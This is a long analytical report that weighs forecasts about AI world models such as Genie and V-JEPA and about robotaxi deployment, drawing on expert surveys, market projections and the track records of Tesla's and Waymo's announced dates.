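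Nearly two of the five years have passed, and world models have not displaced language models. Google DeepMind's newest system instead combines the two, with Gemini models interpreting the user's prompts and planning events while the world model generates the visuals. If such combinations become normal, people will disagree in 2030 about which component is central.

LeCun also told an audience in April 2026 that machines would take "a while" to surpass people in every domain, and that this was "almost certainly much harder than we think", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026). Surpassing people at everything is a different and much harder milestone than the one he forecast at Davos, so this remark doesn't delay that forecast.

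The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation, publishes a yearly survey of future science. Its *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* describes horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, developed with leading researchers. The edition is dated 2026 but appeared around GESDA's October 2025 summit, so each date could be a year later than the table shows.

GESDA's *World-modelling and embodied AI* forecasts a first stage for 2030, most of which had happened before publication. In this stage, vision, sound and language are combined with "rudimentary world models" in simulated environments, and robots' planning makes early advances. In December 2024, Google DeepMind's agent SIMA was following written instructions such as "Open the blue door" inside worlds that Genie 2 generated. Sound followed in October 2026. A strict judge could still require more progress in robot planning, but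 the forecast was so close to being met in 2025 that it is little help in estimating how fast the field is moving.

The later stages have the opposite problem. The 10-year stage consists mostly of comparatives, such as "deeper" and "richer", with no threshold. The 25-year stage requires human-like manipulation, robust causal reasoning, real-time learning and "advanced self-awareness". There is no accepted test for self-awareness, so the stage might never resolve even if robots met the other three requirements.

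GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes significant advances as "still close to 10 years away and highly uncertain". The researchers it consulted rated the uncertainty of future breakthroughs, their likely effects and the scope for acting now. These ratings can help readers decide which fields deserve attention, but they are not probabilities that a stage will be reached by its forecast date.

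Companies have been more cautious about dates. Google DeepMind's announcements of Genie 3 and Genie 4 call such models a step towards AGI but give no year for the next one. The Genie team came closest to a timetable in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview at Google's 2026 developer conference, when it said, "Compared to LLMs, we are in 2021." ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so at the same pace its counterpart for world models would arrive between spring 2027 and spring 2028. But the team was describing a market in which companies build very different things under one name, and it gave no reason to think that the two fields move at the same speed.

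### How long a generated world stays consistent

There is no agreed definition of "mature", so maturity has to be judged by what users would want from a world model. The simplest requirement is that the world stays the same when the user turns away and back.

| Model | Announced | Duration given by Google DeepMind | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Consistent for up to a minute; most examples last 10–20 seconds | Real-time play only at reduced quality |
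| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Consistent for a few minutes; visual memory of up to one minute | Real-time play at 24 frames a second |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Around a minute of continuous interaction | Sound, greater realism and live changes to the world |

Extrapolating from the first two rows would have greatly overestimated Genie 4's duration. If "a few minutes" means three, the duration tripled in eight months, or doubled every five months. At that rate, Genie 4's duration would have been about 23 minutes, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives about one minute.

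This doesn't mean the technology went backwards. Genie 4 produces sound and more realistic pictures, which presumably leaves less computing power for each second of play. The table also mixes different quantities. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, distinguish how long a world stays consistent from how far back the model's memory of what it showed reaches. Genie 4's limit is on session length, which a company could raise by spending more on chips without improving the model's memory.

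Most users would notice the model's lapses in memory. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of someone who walks through a castle, turns a corner and comes back to find an extra tower. This might be acceptable to a film-maker trying out a shot, but not to the designer of a lasting game world. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects drift, more so in long sessions and after several complicated edits.

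Four of the five limitations Google listed for Genie 3 are still on the list for Genie 4, fourteen months later: short sessions, unreliable interaction between several characters, inaccurate real places, and text that is often legible only if the user supplied it. There was progress, though, by the ordinary standard of a product on sale. Google first offered Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators, while *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, three weeks after the model's debut.

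A better measure would adapt METR's method. Testers could place an object in a generated room, walk away for a set time, then return and record whether it was still there. The time away after which half the objects are still there would be a 50% memory horizon, which could be compared between companies. Google DeepMind did something similar informally when it told SIMA to go behind a house in a Genie 2 world to see whether the surroundings stayed consistent.

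### How well a world obeys physics

A simulated world can stay consistent and still be wrong, for example if dropped glasses always bounce. Physics-IQ, a benchmark from early 2025, gives video models the opening seconds of filmed experiments and compares the models' continuations with what really happened. The models tested had a very limited grasp of physics, and it was unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. The benchmark's top score is the agreement between two real recordings of the same experiment, because real experiments don't repeat exactly.

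That method suits models that generate video. JEPA models don't, but a tester can measure their prediction error instead. The tester shows the model one clip in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and another in which the ball vanishes. The model passes if its predictions are further from the features of the impossible clip. IntPhys 2, which Meta released in June 2025, uses pairs of this kind. People identified the impossible events almost perfectly, while most of the models tested performed close to chance.

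Guessing alone gives 50%, which makes scores look better than they are. If a model understands a share q of the pairs and guesses the rest, it scores

s = q + (1 − q) ÷ 2

so q = 2s − 1. A score of 60% therefore corresponds to understanding only a fifth of the pairs.

Those results are at least about a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field. In July 2026 LeCun said that AMI Labs' models could spot impossible events (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). This is progress if the models can also do it on clips that the company did not choose. But according to Tech Times, preprints from LeCun's own circle, published about six weeks earlier, show that current models "stay brittle". Noticing that a ball has vanished is also much easier than predicting where one will land.

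Genie's physics is also harder to assess because the model is supposed to break the laws of physics when a prompt calls for it. Users ask for dragons and rivers of flowing glass, and one of Google DeepMind's own examples is a laboratory robot whose drops of liquid set off electric sparks. Someone using Genie to train a robot needs it to obey the laws of physics otherwise, and a physics score averaged over all kinds of scenes would not show whether it does.

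### Whether what works in the model works in reality

For robots and cars, the most convincing test of a world model is whether a machine that trains or plans in it performs well in the real world. V-JEPA 2 passed a modest version of this test in 2025, when Meta's researchers used the model to make robot arms pick up and put down objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Tidying a kitchen would be harder because it would require hundreds of such movements in the right order, with drawers and people in the way.

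The Genie results are further from this test. SIMA pursues goals in generated worlds and succeeds or fails only there. In the robotics example for Genie 4, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and Genie 4 renders a robot carrying it out. Google DeepMind describes this as exploring early applications. The video is a prediction that the plan would work, and somebody still has to try it on a real robot.

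A world model's predictions can be accurate on average and still be unsafe to act on. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 plans, of which five would work. Its world model correctly approves all five but wrongly approves 1% of the others, or about ten plans. If the robot picks at random from the 15 approved plans, it fails two times in three, even though the model judged 99% of the plans correctly. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would fail about one time in six. Planning makes small errors matter more because the search picks out plans that the model wrongly rates as good. Training in a world model has the same weakness, since a robot can learn to rely on a quirk of the simulation.

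Better simulation would also leave part of the problem unsolved. According to heise online, robotics teams still struggle with control, such that robots can't yet reliably grasp any object or walk on any surface. Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the Genie research, sees the greatest potential for world models in the next stage, when robots must cope with unpredictable people. Interaction between several characters is still one of Genie 4's weaknesses.

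### Rare situations for driverless cars

Self-driving car companies already use world models, mainly to simulate situations that their cars rarely encounter. A fleet that drives a million miles a week encounters a once-in-ten-million-miles event about five times a year, each time in a different form, while a simulator can produce a thousand versions of it in an afternoon.

*A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) explains how a world model compresses camera images, laser scans (lidar), radar and maps into one internal state and predicts how that state will change under different actions by the car. An engineer can specify a scene with a street map, boxes that mark the other vehicles and a written description. Moving one box into the car's lane turns an ordinary scene into a near-collision. Some systems generate variations on situations in which a driving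 system failed.

Waymo uses the same underlying model as Genie to simulate events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The British company Wayve built its own models from its driving data. Its GAIA-1 model treats video, text and the car's controls as a single stream and can generate controllable clips about a minute long. Its successor, GAIA-2, adds multiple camera views and interacting road users. Nvidia supplies world models, under the name Cosmos, to other developers of robots and cars.

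A broad model such as Genie has an advantage for the strangest cases because it learns from general video. It can put an elephant on a road, for example, even though driving fleets have recorded hardly any. But how the simulated elephant reacts to an approaching car is largely a guess, and if it always steps aside, the car may learn that it need not brake. For less exotic events, such as a dropped mattress, developers can check the simulated scenes against the few real recordings they have.

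Sensors are another constraint. Most of the image-based models that Feng and colleagues list generate only 2D images, but a car that also uses lidar needs matching lidar data for the same scene. A few of the listed models generate both.

Simulation cannot show how often these events happen either. If a car fails in 10% of simulated scenes in which a mattress falls off a lorry, the danger still depends on how often that happens on real roads, which only real driving can establish.

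### Whether driverless service has to wait

LeCun argues that AI's poor grasp of the physical world explains why Level 5 cars and domestic robots do not exist, according to the French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Driverless service can still spread to many cities before world models mature. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, four years before Genie 2, and was in 14 cities by September 2026, when no model passed all three of the tests above.

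Waymo's cars have always had to predict what other road users will do, and this prediction can fairly be called a world model. But that makes the claim almost true by definition, and it no longer bears on LeCun's architecture or GESDA's stages. A car also needs much less from a world model than a household robot. At 30 miles an hour it travels about 130 metres in ten seconds, so a model that is accurate for ten seconds is enough for most decisions in a city. A robot that spends half an hour in a kitchen has to remember what it put in each cupboard.

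In his slides, LeCun asks why AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. This is a real weakness, but it mainly raises costs. A company can make up for slow learning with millions of miles of data, and it can avoid many strange situations by restricting where and when its cars operate. Someone forecasting how many cities will have driverless taxis in 2030 therefore doesn't need to add a stage for mature world models, though better simulation may well speed up deployment. Neither remedy works for Level 5, where a car must be able to drive anywhere without such restrictions, so LeCun may still be right that Level 5 requires mature world models.

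## Expert surveys and market projections for driverless cars

Most forecasts of how far driverless taxis (robotaxis) will spread come from surveys of experts or from market researchers' models. The industry leaders surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* expect robotaxis to operate on a large scale around the world in 2030, a year later than those surveyed in 2023 expected. In another survey, the median expert predicted that robotaxis would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 8%. Waymo's growth so far fits the lower figure better. The world had about 6,500 robotaxis at the end of 2025, and projections for the mid-2030s range from 700,000 to 3.6 million.

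### McKinsey's dates and how fast they slip

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed the industry three times, about two years apart. The slip rates in the table are based on a gap of exactly two years between the last two surveys.

| Milestone | Date in the 2023 survey | Date in the latest survey | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis on a large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 0.5 |
| City pilots of Level 4 private cars | 2030 | 2032 | 1 |
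| Viable driverless trucks | 2031 | 2032 | 0.5 |

If the latest survey took place in 2025, large-scale robotaxis were then expected in five years. A slip rate of 0.5 stretches those five years to 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10, moving the date to 2035. The same calculation puts driverless trucks in 2039 and implies that the private-car pilots will never arrive.

The slip rates are too imprecise to take literally, because McKinsey gives only whole years. A move from 2029 to 2030 could be a delay of anything from a few days to almost two years, so the true slip rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Different people may also have answered each survey.

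The forecast dates slipped even as driverless services grew to more than 700,000 rides a week worldwide. Cost seems to be a large part of the reason, since respondents ranked it as a bigger problem than technology or liability. Their estimates of development costs rose only slightly for robotaxis but by 50–60% for trucks, which are further from commercial use. McKinsey suggests that companies underestimate what it takes to get from testing to deployment, and that robotaxi developers have already learned this.

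"Large scale" is not defined by a number of cars or cities, so there is no clear way to judge whether the 2030 forecast has been met. Under a loose definition, the US and China could already qualify. The respondents also expected robotaxis to take three to seven years to become widely available in every region, with Europe and the rest of Asia well behind those two countries.

Opinion about private cars changed more. In 2023, 52% of respondents expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or higher. Now 39% do, and 49% expect it to centre on "Level 2+" in 2035. Level 2+ is an industry label, not an SAE level, for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but require them to keep watching the road.

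### The World Economic Forum and BCG scenarios

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a white paper written with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reaches a similar conclusion about private cars. The table gives its forecast for new cars sold worldwide in 2035, along with the cost of each system. The Level 3 share is the remainder after subtracting the other shares.

| Level | Share of new cars in 2035 | Cost of the system |
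|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | – |
| 1 | 10% | Similar to Level 2 |
| 2 | 38% | Under $700 |
| 2+ | 21% | Up to $3,000 |
| 3 | About 3% | $7,000–10,000 |
| 4 | 4% | Nearly the same as Level 3 |

Level 3 does so badly because of its costs. It needs almost the same equipment as Level 4, but the driver must be ready to take over within about ten seconds and so can't sleep. The manufacturer is also liable while the system is driving, which makes car makers reluctant to sell it widely.

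The forecast depends on assumptions about consumer trust, prices, technology, regulation, and how well the surrounding industry prepares, which the Forum and BCG varied one at a time. Technological breakthroughs would raise the Level 4 share from 4% to 7.5%, and tight regulation after serious crashes would cut it to 0.5%. The effects can't be added, because the five unfavourable cases together would subtract 11.5 points from a share of 4%. But several would probably occur together, since a crash serious enough to tighten regulation would also reduce consumer trust, so the uncertainty is wider than any single case shows.

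Goldman Sachs was more optimistic about private cars, even after lowering its forecast for Level 3. It predicted that Level 3 cars would account for up to 10% of new car sales in 2030 and Level 4 cars for around 2.5%.

The Forum and BCG predict large robotaxi fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035. The high scenario assumes strong public interest and governments that push for adoption. In the low scenario, safety concerns persist and the industry's preparations lag, but the authorities are "neutral" rather than opposed. The low figure of 40 is not a worst case, because neither scenario covers a government that bans robotaxis after a fatal crash.

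The city forecast already looks cautious. The Forum and BCG counted one city in 2020 and six in 2024, and expected at least 13 by 2026. By mid-September 2026, Waymo alone served 15 in the US, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026). Going from 13 cities in 2026 to 40 in 2035 means doubling every five and a half years, whereas the count had just doubled in two. But the forecast covers only cities with "significant" fleets, so some of Waymo's newest cities might not count.

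The white paper's summary also projects that autonomous trucks will account for up to 30% of new US truck sales in 2035. In the detailed forecast, this figure applies to trucks making medium-distance trips between fixed hubs. The share is about 2% for deliveries within cities, where drivers also load and unload.

### What share of ride-hailing trips experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question that is much easier to score, about the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that vehicles at Level 4 or above will provide in 2027 and 2030. The answer will come from companies' reports or, if those aren't good enough, from at least three outside experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the regular surveys that included this question. They cover 339 AI experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people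 who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The table shows each group's median forecast and how quickly robotaxi rides would have to double to reach it. The calculation starts from Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week in mid-2026, which is about 0.5% of US ride-hailing trips (13.6 million a day). It assumes that the forecasts are for the end of the year and that the total number of trips stays the same.

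| Group | Median for 2027 | Doubling time needed | Median for 2030 | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 4.8 months | 20% | 10 months |
| Public | 5% | 5.5 months | 12% | 12 months |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 9 months | 8% | 14 months |

Waymo's reported weekly rides doubled in about a year, from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in April 2026. It repeated the 500,000 figure in July 2026, which suggests that growth had stalled for a quarter. All three medians for 2027 therefore look too high unless another company expands very quickly. Reaching the superforecasters' median for 2030 would take slightly slower growth than Waymo achieved between April 2025 and April 2026, while reaching the experts' median would take faster growth for four and a half years.

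Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 10% to 40%, compared with 3% to 25% for superforecasters. The typical expert was also unsure, giving a 25% chance that the share would be below 8% and a 25% chance that it would be above 35%. Experts' fields explained little of the disagreement. Across the whole survey, Murphy and colleagues found significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 7.8% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

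The experts' written reasons help explain the high forecasts. One expert noted that Waymo had 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 in 2026. Growth at that rate would give 1.4% of trips at the start of 2028 and 18% at the start of 2031, but the expert forecast higher shares on the grounds that Tesla could deploy five times as many cars. Waymo now has about 3,600 to 3,800 cars, close to the planned 3,500. The 1.4% is a fifth of the experts' median for 2027, so most of them must have been counting on Tesla or on a sharp acceleration. People with low forecasts pointed to snow, labour opposition, and the work of adapting the system to each new city. They also distrusted a technology "absolutely notorious historically for overpromising".

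Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the study, explains his own numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He predicted 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, based on a doubling every year. Both figures follow from the 0.27% that the Institute gave as the share at the end of 2024:

0.27% × 2³ = 2.2%

0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3%

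Mayland warned that a single year of flat growth would halve the forecast for 2030 to 8.6%, close to the superforecasters' median.

He also advised checking whether the starting figure matches the way the question will resolve. The Institute labelled the 0.27% as a figure for late 2024 but calculated it from the number of rides Waymo reported in April 2025, so his curve starts about four months early. On that curve, robotaxis should have 1.1% of trips by the end of 2026. FutureSearch forecasts 650,000 Waymo rides a week for the fourth quarter, which would be 0.7% of trips, about eight months behind the curve. Roughly half of that gap comes from the mislabelled starting point.

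The wording also leaves unclear whether the 2030 share is an average over the year or the level in December. If rides double annually, a December level of 11% corresponds to a yearly average of about 8%.

### Whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. When the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate.

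Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On four questions, about scores on three benchmarks and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. If driverless cars are comparable to these AI benchmarks, this is a reason to favour the experts' 20%.

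The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic about equipment that companies had to build, pay for and get permission to install.

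Robotaxis have something in common with both hydrogen plants and olympiad problems. But they already work in 15 US cities, and the ride-hailing question measures how fast companies can add cars and depots and get permits. That looks more like building hydrogen plants than solving olympiad problems, so the superforecasters' 8% seems the better guess. However, a handful of questions from one tournament is weak evidence for this.

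Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it also showed no advantage over the rule. This gives Mayland's method some support. The Institute cautions that simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which robotaxi rides are not.

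### The growth behind Berg Insight's projection

The market research firm Berg Insight published a projection for the whole world in October 2026. Malinga (2026), in *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*, reports that the firm puts the fleet at 6,500 when 2025 ended and expects 1.53 million robotaxis in 2036. Over 11 years, the implied annual growth is

(1,530,000 ÷ 6,500)^(1/11) − 1 = 64%

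which means a doubling about every 17 months.

Waymo has been growing faster than that. Its fleet grew by around 150% in a year, from about 1,500 cars in mid-2025 to as many as 3,800. However, it had been adding a fairly steady 265 to 300 cars a month, and adding the same number each month means a lower percentage growth rate as the fleet gets larger. At that pace, a fleet of 3,800 would grow by about 90% in the first year and 47% in the second, which is already below the rate Berg Insight's projection requires.

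To grow at a constant 64% a year, the industry would have to add about 350 cars a month in 2026, 2,500 a month in 2030 and 50,000 a month in 2036, not counting replacements for old ones. Berg Insight expects purpose-built vehicles to become cheaper with volume and better AI to reduce the engineering work in each new city. Both expectations are plausible, but the projection depends on them.

Berg Insight also expects passenger fares to bring in $158.7 billion in 2036, up from $260 million in 2025. Each car would earn about $104,000 a year, or $284 a day. At Waymo's current 20 trips a day, each trip would cost about $14, which would not surprise an American passenger today. But BCG, in a later study, expects US fares to fall to around 80 cents a kilometre once fleets reach full scale. At that price, $14 pays for an 18-kilometre ride, which is long for a city taxi. The robotaxi fleet could therefore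 reach its projected size and still earn much less than projected.

According to BCG's study, starting a commercial robotaxi service in a US city takes up to two years and $15–30 million, and operators then add only 250 to 300 cars a year there. If 80 cities each added 300 cars a year for nine years, the total would be 216,000. BCG projects between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis by 2035. Even the low end would require operators to expand several times faster than they do now, and BCG expects better technology to speed them up.

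### Why the projections differ

Some projections cover the fleet, meaning all the cars in service, and others cover annual sales. S&P Global Mobility (2026) forecasts sales of Level 4 vehicles for mobility services. Counterpoint Research (2026) forecasts the size of the fleet and gives a separate sales figure in *Global Robotaxi L4 Vehicle Sales Market to Reach $54 Billion by 2035* (2026). The bank Macquarie also forecasts fleet size, as reported in Gasgoo's *Macquarie*.

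| Forecaster | What it counts, worldwide | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| S&amp;P Global Mobility | Sales in one year | About 500,000 in 2035 |
| Counterpoint Research | Sales in one year | 1.3 million in 2035 |
| BCG | Fleet | 700,000 to 3 million in 2035 |
| Berg Insight | Fleet | 1.53 million in 2036 |
| Macquarie | Fleet | Over 3 million in 2035 |
| Counterpoint Research | Fleet | 3.6 million in 2035 |

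S&P Global Mobility's forecast of 500,000 annual sales in 2035 is compatible with several of the others, although it looks like the most pessimistic. It starts from fewer than 10,000 sales in 2025. If sales grow from 10,000 at a constant percentage rate and each car lasts five years, the fleet in 2035 will be about 1.3 million. BCG's base case is almost the same, with 850,000 robotaxis in China, 350,000 in the US and 120,000 in Europe.

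Forecasts also depend on region and vehicle type. Goldman Sachs expects about 3 million autonomous vehicles on US roads in 2035, nearly nine times BCG's figure for US robotaxis. The two figures are comparable only if Goldman's excludes private cars. Three million would be 1% of the 300 million vehicles in the country. Definitions of a robotaxi vary too. Berg Insight's includes services with a safety driver on board. Counting only cars with no one in the driver's seat would give a smaller fleet today and therefore faster growth to the same endpoint.

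Real disagreement remains after these adjustments. Counterpoint projects a fleet more than five times the low end of BCG's range, although both count robotaxis worldwide in the same year.

### Which forecasts can be scored before 2030

The forecast for the driverless share of ride-hailing trips in 2027 is the only numerical one here that formally resolves before 2030, using data up to 1 January 2028. A share below 1% would mean the median expert was clearly wrong, and would also count against the superforecasters' forecast. The 2026 forecast for the number of cities with a "significant" fleet has probably come true already, depending on how "significant" is defined.

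McKinsey's next survey can test the slip rate, but not the forecast date. If it takes place in 2027 and respondents still say 2030, the slip rate since the previous survey will be zero; if they say 2032, it will be one year per calendar year.

Berg Insight's projection ends a decade from now, but at a constant growth rate of 64% a year, the fleet would reach about 29,000 vehicles at the end of 2028 and 78,000 at the end of 2030. Falling short of those numbers would not refute the projection, because growth could speed up later. Macquarie forecasts more than 500,000 robotaxis by 2030, which requires the fleet to double roughly every ten months from 7,000 in 2025. A fleet of 100,000 in 2030 would be far below Macquarie's forecast but slightly ahead of Berg Insight's constant-growth path.

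Some older forecasts for 2030 have effectively failed already. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) reported research projecting that shared self-driving electric cars could account for about a quarter of US miles. Automotive Fleet described a report that predicted self-driving cars would account for 95% of all car miles. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million in total, which is less than 0.01% of one year's mileage.

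## Dates announced by Tesla and Waymo

Tesla and Waymo control much of what outside forecasters have to guess about their driverless services, but both have predicted large fleets years too early. In 2019 Tesla promised a million robotaxis for 2020, but it had about 1,300 in December 2026. Waymo expected up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022 and had fewer than 4,500 vehicles of all kinds in November 2026. Both companies are much better at predicting when they will open in a particular city. Waymo has recently opened on schedule, and Tesla has usually been weeks or months late.

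### Tesla's promises

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made most of these promises at events or on calls with investors. Delays for promises not yet met are counted up to 5 December 2026.

| Stated | Promise | Due | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive by the deadline | At least 8 years |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | About 1,300 vehicles now | At least 5.9 years |
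| October 2024 | Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel | End of 2026 | In service since September 2026 | None |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with no Tesla employee in the car | June 2025 | Began with safety monitors on board; first rides without them in January 2026 | 7 months |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi service for half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area at the deadline | At least 11 months |
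| January 2026 | Service in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, Tampa, Phoenix and Las Vegas | End of June 2026 | Five are open; Phoenix and Las Vegas were not by mid-November | From none to over 4 months |
| October 2026 | Cybercabs may reach customers | End of 2026 | Not yet due | – |

At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner reported crossing from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking over from the car, though he sat behind the wheel and supervised. This trip, made without Tesla's involvement, is the closest anyone has come to the coast-to-coast drive the company announced. On a generous reading, it achieved that goal eight years late.

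Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was less absurd than it now sounds, because he expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into taxis. The forecast therefore depended on the software and on the computers in those cars. In January 2025 Musk conceded that owners who had paid for self-driving would need a newer computer than the one Tesla installed in 2019. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, lists a million robotaxis among the targets in the ten-year pay package that shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025.

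Half the US population is about 170 million people. The Austin and San Francisco Bay metropolitan areas, where Tesla operated at the end of 2025, have about 9 million, or less than 3% of the US population. Even today, the metropolitan areas where Tesla runs cars without supervisors have about 34 million people, or 10%, and its cars serve only parts of those areas.

*Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that a customer who received a Cybercab this year could not use it, so Tesla could meet its newest promised date without delivering much. The US road safety regulator has also sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days. In January 2026, Musk also said that robotaxis would be widespread in the US by the end of the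 year, a prediction too vague to score.

### Waymo's promises

Waymo has made fewer public promises, and some of its largest numbers came with the words "up to".

| Stated or reported | Promise | Due | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars (Sergey Brin, for Google) | 2017 | Public driverless service opened in October 2020 | 3 years |
| March 2018 | A self-driving taxi service opens | End of 2018 | Opened on time with drivers on board; without them in October 2020 | 1.8 years |
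| March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars built for Waymo in two years of production | About 2022 | 4,488 vehicles of all kinds in November 2026 | At least 3.9 years |
| May 2018 | Up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | No end date | Waymo stopped using the minivans in 2023 | – |
| November 2025 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando open to riders | 2026 | First riders in January and February 2026 | None |
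| September 2026 | 1 million rides a week | End of 2026 | Over 500,000 in September | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | 8,000 vehicles | End of 2026 | 4,488 in November | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | 20,000 vehicles | End of 2027 | 4,488 in November | Not yet due |

In 2018 Waymo said that 20,000 Jaguars could provide a million trips a day, or 50 per car. Its cars now average about 18 trips a day (500,000 trips a week ÷ 7 days ÷ 4,000 cars). Waymo overestimated both the number of cars and how many trips each would make.

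Waymo will almost certainly miss its targets for the end of 2026. *Battle for the Backseat* (Song, 2026) gives the goal as a million weekly rides. To reach it on time, Waymo would have to double its rides in four months, but the last doubling took a year. At that pace, it would reach the goal in about September 2027, nine months late.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that Waymo aims to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and would pay for the expansion with part of the $5 billion it had just borrowed. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds an intermediate goal of 8,000. These targets come from people familiar with Waymo's plans, not from an announcement.

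Waymo does not publish its exact fleet size, but its safety recalls give a good estimate because they list the number of vehicles affected. TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* describes a recall from June 2026. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, describes another from November. The second recall covers 617 more vehicles than the first, an increase of about 120 a month over a little more than five months. Waymo would need to add about 3,500 vehicles in December to reach 8,000, and then 1,000 a month in 2027 to reach 20,000.

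| Growth from 4,488 vehicles | Date of the 20,000th |
|---|---|
| 1,200 a month | End of 2027, as planned |
| Doubling every year | Early 2029 |
| 300 a month, Waymo's earlier pace | Early 2031 |
| 120 a month, the pace since June | 2037 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Recalls may not cover every vehicle, and Waymo is replacing its Jaguars with a new minivan that it has only begun to use in large numbers. Waymo can also afford to expand faster, since a $5 billion loan would buy 16,000 vehicles at over $300,000 each. But the loan alone is not enough evidence that Waymo will expand ten times as fast.

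If Waymo had 20,000 cars at the end of 2027, and each made as many trips as its cars do today, they would provide about 2.5 million trips a week. That is 2.6% of US ride-hailing trips, slightly more than the superforecasters' median for that date and much less than the experts' 7%.

### Two approaches and the forecasts they imply

Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras, and compare what they sense with a detailed map that Waymo made in advance. The sensors fail in different ways. Low sun can blind a camera, for example, but does not affect radar. The car uses the map to work out where to expect a lane or a traffic light. The drawback is that Waymo has to prepare every new area. *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (AFP, 2026) reports that the company plans to start in a German city by mapping the streets and testing cars with specialist drivers at the wheel.

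Cities then open in stages. In Dallas, Waymo admitted riders from a waiting list in February 2026, carried nearly 150,000 of them, and opened to everyone on 4 August. It was to test cars on freeways without a driver next, the last step before offering those routes to the public. A new city starts with dozens of cars and may later have hundreds, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). The stages appear to be getting shorter, since San Diego and Tampa went from first riders to everyone in six weeks.

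This approach implies steady growth, which outsiders can forecast and check by counting new cities. Waymo opened in nine cities in the first nine months of 2026. Half the US population lives in the 38 or so largest metropolitan areas, and Waymo is in about 15 of them. If it added nine to twelve more a year, largest first, it would reach all 38 between late 2028 and mid-2029. This rough estimate assumes that regulators in places such as New York and Boston agree, and many residents would still live outside the service area.

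Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network that learns from its customers' driving. 苏 reports that Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier. These customers supervise the car themselves, and their cars supply examples of rare events from all over the country. Tesla can send improved software to all of them within weeks. Because the system does not use lidar or detailed maps, software that can drive in Austin can in principle drive in Denver.

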